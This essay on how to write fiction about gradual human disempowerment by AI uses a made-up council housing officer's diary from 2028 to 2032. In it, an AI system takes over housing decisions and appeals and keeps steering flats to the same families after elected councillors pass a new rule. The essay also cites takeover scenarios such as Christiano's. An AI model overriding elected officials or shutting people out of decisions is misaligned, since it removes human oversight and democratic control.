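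> *3 March 2028.* I decided 32 cases without a recommendation. The other eight are the easy ones, and I only check the recommendations. One put the Hassans in a fourth-floor flat, which is daft with Mr Hassan's knees, so I moved them to the ground floor at Alder Court. Families now hear from us in three weeks instead of nine.

> *2 March 2029.* Unassisted decisions: 26. The system went back through the old files and found eleven families we'd wrongly turned down, one of them by me. They've all got keys now. I went round to say sorry to Mrs Doyle and she gave me a spider plant.

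> *1 March 2030.* Unassisted: 21. There were no children in B&Bs at Christmas, for the first time since I started here. On Tuesday I had to give evidence to three councillors at Mr Brannigan's appeal. They went against me, two to one, so he goes up the list. The radiator in that room is still broken.

> *7 March 2031.* Unassisted: 17. Appeals come back from the system the same day now, which is kinder. People used to wait four months and not sleep. There's a carpet in the old appeals room and we have yoga there on Thursdays. My back is much better.

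> *5 March 2032.* I made 14 manual decisions. Stuart says that's high and asked if I need support. Forty decisions a week still go out with my name on them. The Lowes wanted to be near her mother, so I ticked "disagree" and wrote out why. The same flat came back with reasons, and they were good. Nobody waits more than a week now. The spider plant has had babies.

The number in the form is the diary's main fixed marker:

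| Year | Cases a week decided without a recommendation | Fall since the last entry | Total fall since 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 | – | – |
| 2028 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2029 | 26 | 6 | 35% |
| 2030 | 21 | 5 | 48% |
| 2031 | 17 | 4 | 58% |
| 2032 | 14 | 3 | 65% |

Denise makes about a fifth fewer of these decisions each year than the year before, and by the end she has lost nearly two thirds of them. But she loses fewer each year, as the fishermen do when their losses are counted in tonnes, so the change would seem to her to be levelling off. She copies the figure down because the form has a box for it, so the novelist doesn't have to explain why a woman who has accepted the change keeps statistics on it.

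The label on the box changes, but the number in it can still be compared across years. In 2027, Denise decides cases. By 2032 the same activity is called "manual", a word that suggests doing things the hard way. Her manager, Stuart, thinks 14 is a lot because his baseline is lower than the one she started with, and she doesn't argue. Forty cases still go out under her name, so she doesn't just have less work.

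The weekly count can't show how much influence Denise has, so the story tests it with two families. In 2028 she disagrees with a recommendation, and the Hassans get a ground-floor flat. When she disagrees about the Lowes in 2032, nothing changes. The decision about the Lowes should be a good one, or at least one she could defend. If they ended up somewhere horrible, readers would conclude that the system was bad at housing people, and the story would no longer be about her loss of influence.

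No human hears another appeal after Mr Brannigan's. Denise can't know this at the time, and she remembers the radiator. Readers find out a year later, when she mentions the new arrangement as a kindness and moves on to yoga.

The weekly count concerns an employee's job, but the appeal also shows voters' influence over government. Three people whom local voters had elected, and could remove, overruled an official because a man complained. An election would be a worse marker, because elections could carry on unchanged while voters lost that influence, and Denise would have nothing new to write down. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual disempowerment summary* describes a future in which governments still hold elections every five years but can't change the systems they defer to.

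The benefits in the diary have to be real. If the eleven families turned out to be a computer error, Denise would have been fooled, and readers could tell themselves they would have seen through it. The 2029 entry is the hardest to fit into a story of decline, because when Denise decided all forty cases herself, she sometimes got them wrong, and Mrs Doyle went without a home.

Six years may be too slow, since *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" is relative to scenarios of sudden takeover, and that the whole process might not take many years. The diary is a little more plausible because councils tend to be late adopters. A writer could speed it up by making the entries monthly, but Denise would then be more likely to notice the changes, since she would only have to remember the previous spring.

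### Two ways to spoil the diary

A writer who worries that readers will miss the point may let Denise make it for them:

> *1 March 2030.* On Tuesday a human heard an appeal in this borough for the last time. We are giving away our judgement one case at a time, and nobody notices.

The housing officer can't know that it was the last time. Her saying so also leaves readers nothing to work out, and the story now has to explain why she keeps coming to work. Lauren Olamina sees nearly this much in *Parable of the Sower*, but Butler built the novel around her being a prophet whom few people heed. A housing officer who talks like this is speaking for the author.

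Making Denise notice nothing would be just as false. Some of the daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues followed worried about losing abilities, and the office workers in *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* feel guilty. Denise can be uneasy about something close to the real change. She might try to help a new colleague write a refusal letter and find that she can't remember how she used to begin one. She would blame her age, but readers could suspect that she has lost the skill by relying on AI.

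The opposite mistake is to take out the markers and trust the atmosphere:

> *5 March 2032.* Good year. Another upgrade. Home by half past four most days, back much better. Spider plant has had babies.

All of this could be true of the same Denise, and six such entries would make a pleasant, baffling story about a woman and a plant. Readers might find the upgrade sinister, but only if they had seen the word "disempowerment" on the cover. A writer can test for this by giving the first and last entries to somebody who doesn't know what the story is about and asking what has changed. With the full entries, that person would probably mention who makes the decisions.

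Ngo doesn't need dates or counts because the glasses, the brain scanner, the surgical implant and the discarded body mark the changes clearly. Denise's job has nothing so visible, so a writer has to rely more on the form and the appeals room to show the change.

### What an ordinary feeling can prove

Denise's life would also feel like this if nobody were losing any influence at all. The council might simply have bought a good system, which she could overrule whenever it mattered. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what follows:

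$$\frac{P(L \mid O)}{P(N \mid O)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(O \mid L)}{P(O \mid N)}$$

$L$ means that people are losing influence, $N$ that they are not, and $O$ that life feels ordinary. The left side is the odds that people are losing influence, given that life feels ordinary. If life is equally likely to feel ordinary whether or not people are losing influence, the last fraction is 1 and the feeling doesn't change the odds.

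Stephan Adelson, one of the experts in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *AI's impact by 2040*, predicted that AI's daily influence will "appear to be rather benign and quite useful" to most people. He is a pessimist who expects a war over people's minds and emotions, but an optimist would also predict that AI will appear benign and useful.

So people can't reassure themselves by saying that everything feels fine. Nor can a worried reader treat the general calm as a sign that people have stopped noticing, which is an easy mistake to make after reading a good novel about it. Calm may be very weak evidence against a loss, since some people would notice a real one. Suppose life would feel ordinary in 95% of the futures without a loss and in 80% of those with one. Someone who had put the chance of a loss at 10% should then lower it to about 8.6%.

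Better evidence would come from things that differ between the two cases, such as how often an official's disagreement changes the outcome, or whether anyone can still reverse a decision. A story can give readers an idea of what to count, but it can't supply the evidence itself, because its author made up the figures.

### Who decided that this was a loss

The author made Denise's diary a story of loss by choosing to count cases and to start at forty. If Mrs Doyle kept a diary over the same years, it would begin with a refusal letter and end with her grandchildren in the garden. If she recorded how many weeks the council took to answer people, the figure would fall from nine to one, which is a steeper fall than Denise's, but nobody would see it as a loss.

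Matthew Barnett raised a broader version of this objection in January 2025, in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that gradual, peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people don't generally consider that bad. An earl who recorded how many ministers asked for his advice each year could produce exactly Denise's numbers, but few readers would feel sorry for him.

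The comparison depends on where the influence went. Much of the earl's influence eventually passed to people who had had very little. In Denise's office, it is hard to say who has it now. The councillors no longer hear appeals, but Mr Brannigan hasn't gained the power they gave up. It may have gone to the company that supplies the system, or to nobody in particular. An impartial observer might also count the interests of AI systems, if they have any, but we can't tell from Denise's diary whether they do.

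No starting point is neutral, but a fair story would let readers see which one it chose and would give the other side its best evidence. That evidence includes gains that people notice in daily life. In *Life Improvements in 2030*, niplav (2021) listed ways life might get better, then disavowed the list for having too many big developments and too few small, noticeable changes. A diary can convey small gains such as the Saturday without the folder.

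Large gains belong in the story too, if the author believes in them. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, doctors can cure every disease by the late 2030s. A diarist in that world whose sister had survived cancer would have a strong reason to like how things had gone, and leaving the sister out would be dishonest.

People might gain more say over their own lives, as well as comfort. A woman who speaks little English could use AI to argue her own case in Tigrinya, when she once had to rely on a nephew who left out half of what she said. She would gain this even as the council had less say over the system. A fair story also needs a character who has good reasons for refusing to go back to the old system. If Denise told Mrs Doyle that she missed the old appeals panel, Mrs Doyle might reply that she had never had the nerve to go to it.

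### A break that nobody dies of

Six calm entries can hold a reader's attention, but three hundred pages of them may not, and most writers eventually interrupt the calm. Butler has a mob break through the wall. Even in L's slow history, the United States and China fire weapons at each other's factories on Mars in 2037, though their AI diplomats reach an agreement before anything hits. After a dramatic enough event, readers may decide that the quiet years only led up to it.

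A smaller interruption can show what has changed without reversing the change. *Moira's Day Off* does this by taking away the assistant for a day. In Denise's office, the system could fail for three days. The staff would look for the old forms, spend a morning finding the key to the cabinet, and get through eleven cases between them. Everybody would cheer when the screens came back, and Denise would call it a bit of an adventure.

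But an outage mostly shows that people have lost a skill. To show that they have lost influence, a story needs someone to ask for something different and not get it. Suppose new councillors win an election by promising to house local care workers first. They pass the rule, but the flats still go to the same sorts of families as before. The system's explanation is long, and parts of it are convincing. Denise records it all as a muddle. Christiano's military leaders discover their loss of influence in much the same way, but a council can discover it without anyone resorting to force.

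None of this helps if the real process ends violently. Christiano thought an open takeover might soon follow the quiet phase. If so, every entry in Denise's diary could be accurate, and the diary could still leave out the takeover, the most important event of her life.

### When the story becomes familiar

Readers can get used to stories as well as to conditions. L heads one part of the scenario with a joke about the "AGI frog" getting boiled, which works because the boiling frog is already familiar. Someone who has read a dozen novels about clerks and clever machines might recognize real disempowerment and mistake having heard of it for having dealt with it. Later films and games have already taken away some of the strangeness of Butler's novel.

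It would be hard to test whether fiction has this effect, because people who read such novels probably differ from those who don't. Fiction can also do the opposite, by preserving an old baseline after most people have forgotten it. The story of the tuna in the mackerel nets did that for the Kattegat. It lasted because it contained a fact that somebody could compare with the present, which a general mood of decline doesn't provide.

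A story makes decline seem inevitable if nobody in it could have done otherwise. One more sentence in the diary would help. In 2030, Denise might complain that she couldn't park because of a late council meeting, where members voted 31 to 28 to end the appeals panels to save money. She cares only about the parking, but readers would know that two changed votes could have kept the panels.

*AI 2027* argues that concrete predictions make it possible to see, years later, who was right. Readers can check parts of Denise's diary in the same way, although it isn't a prediction. Mr Brannigan's appeal takes place on 26 February 2030, and anyone who reads the diary after that date can ring the local council and ask who hears appeals like his.
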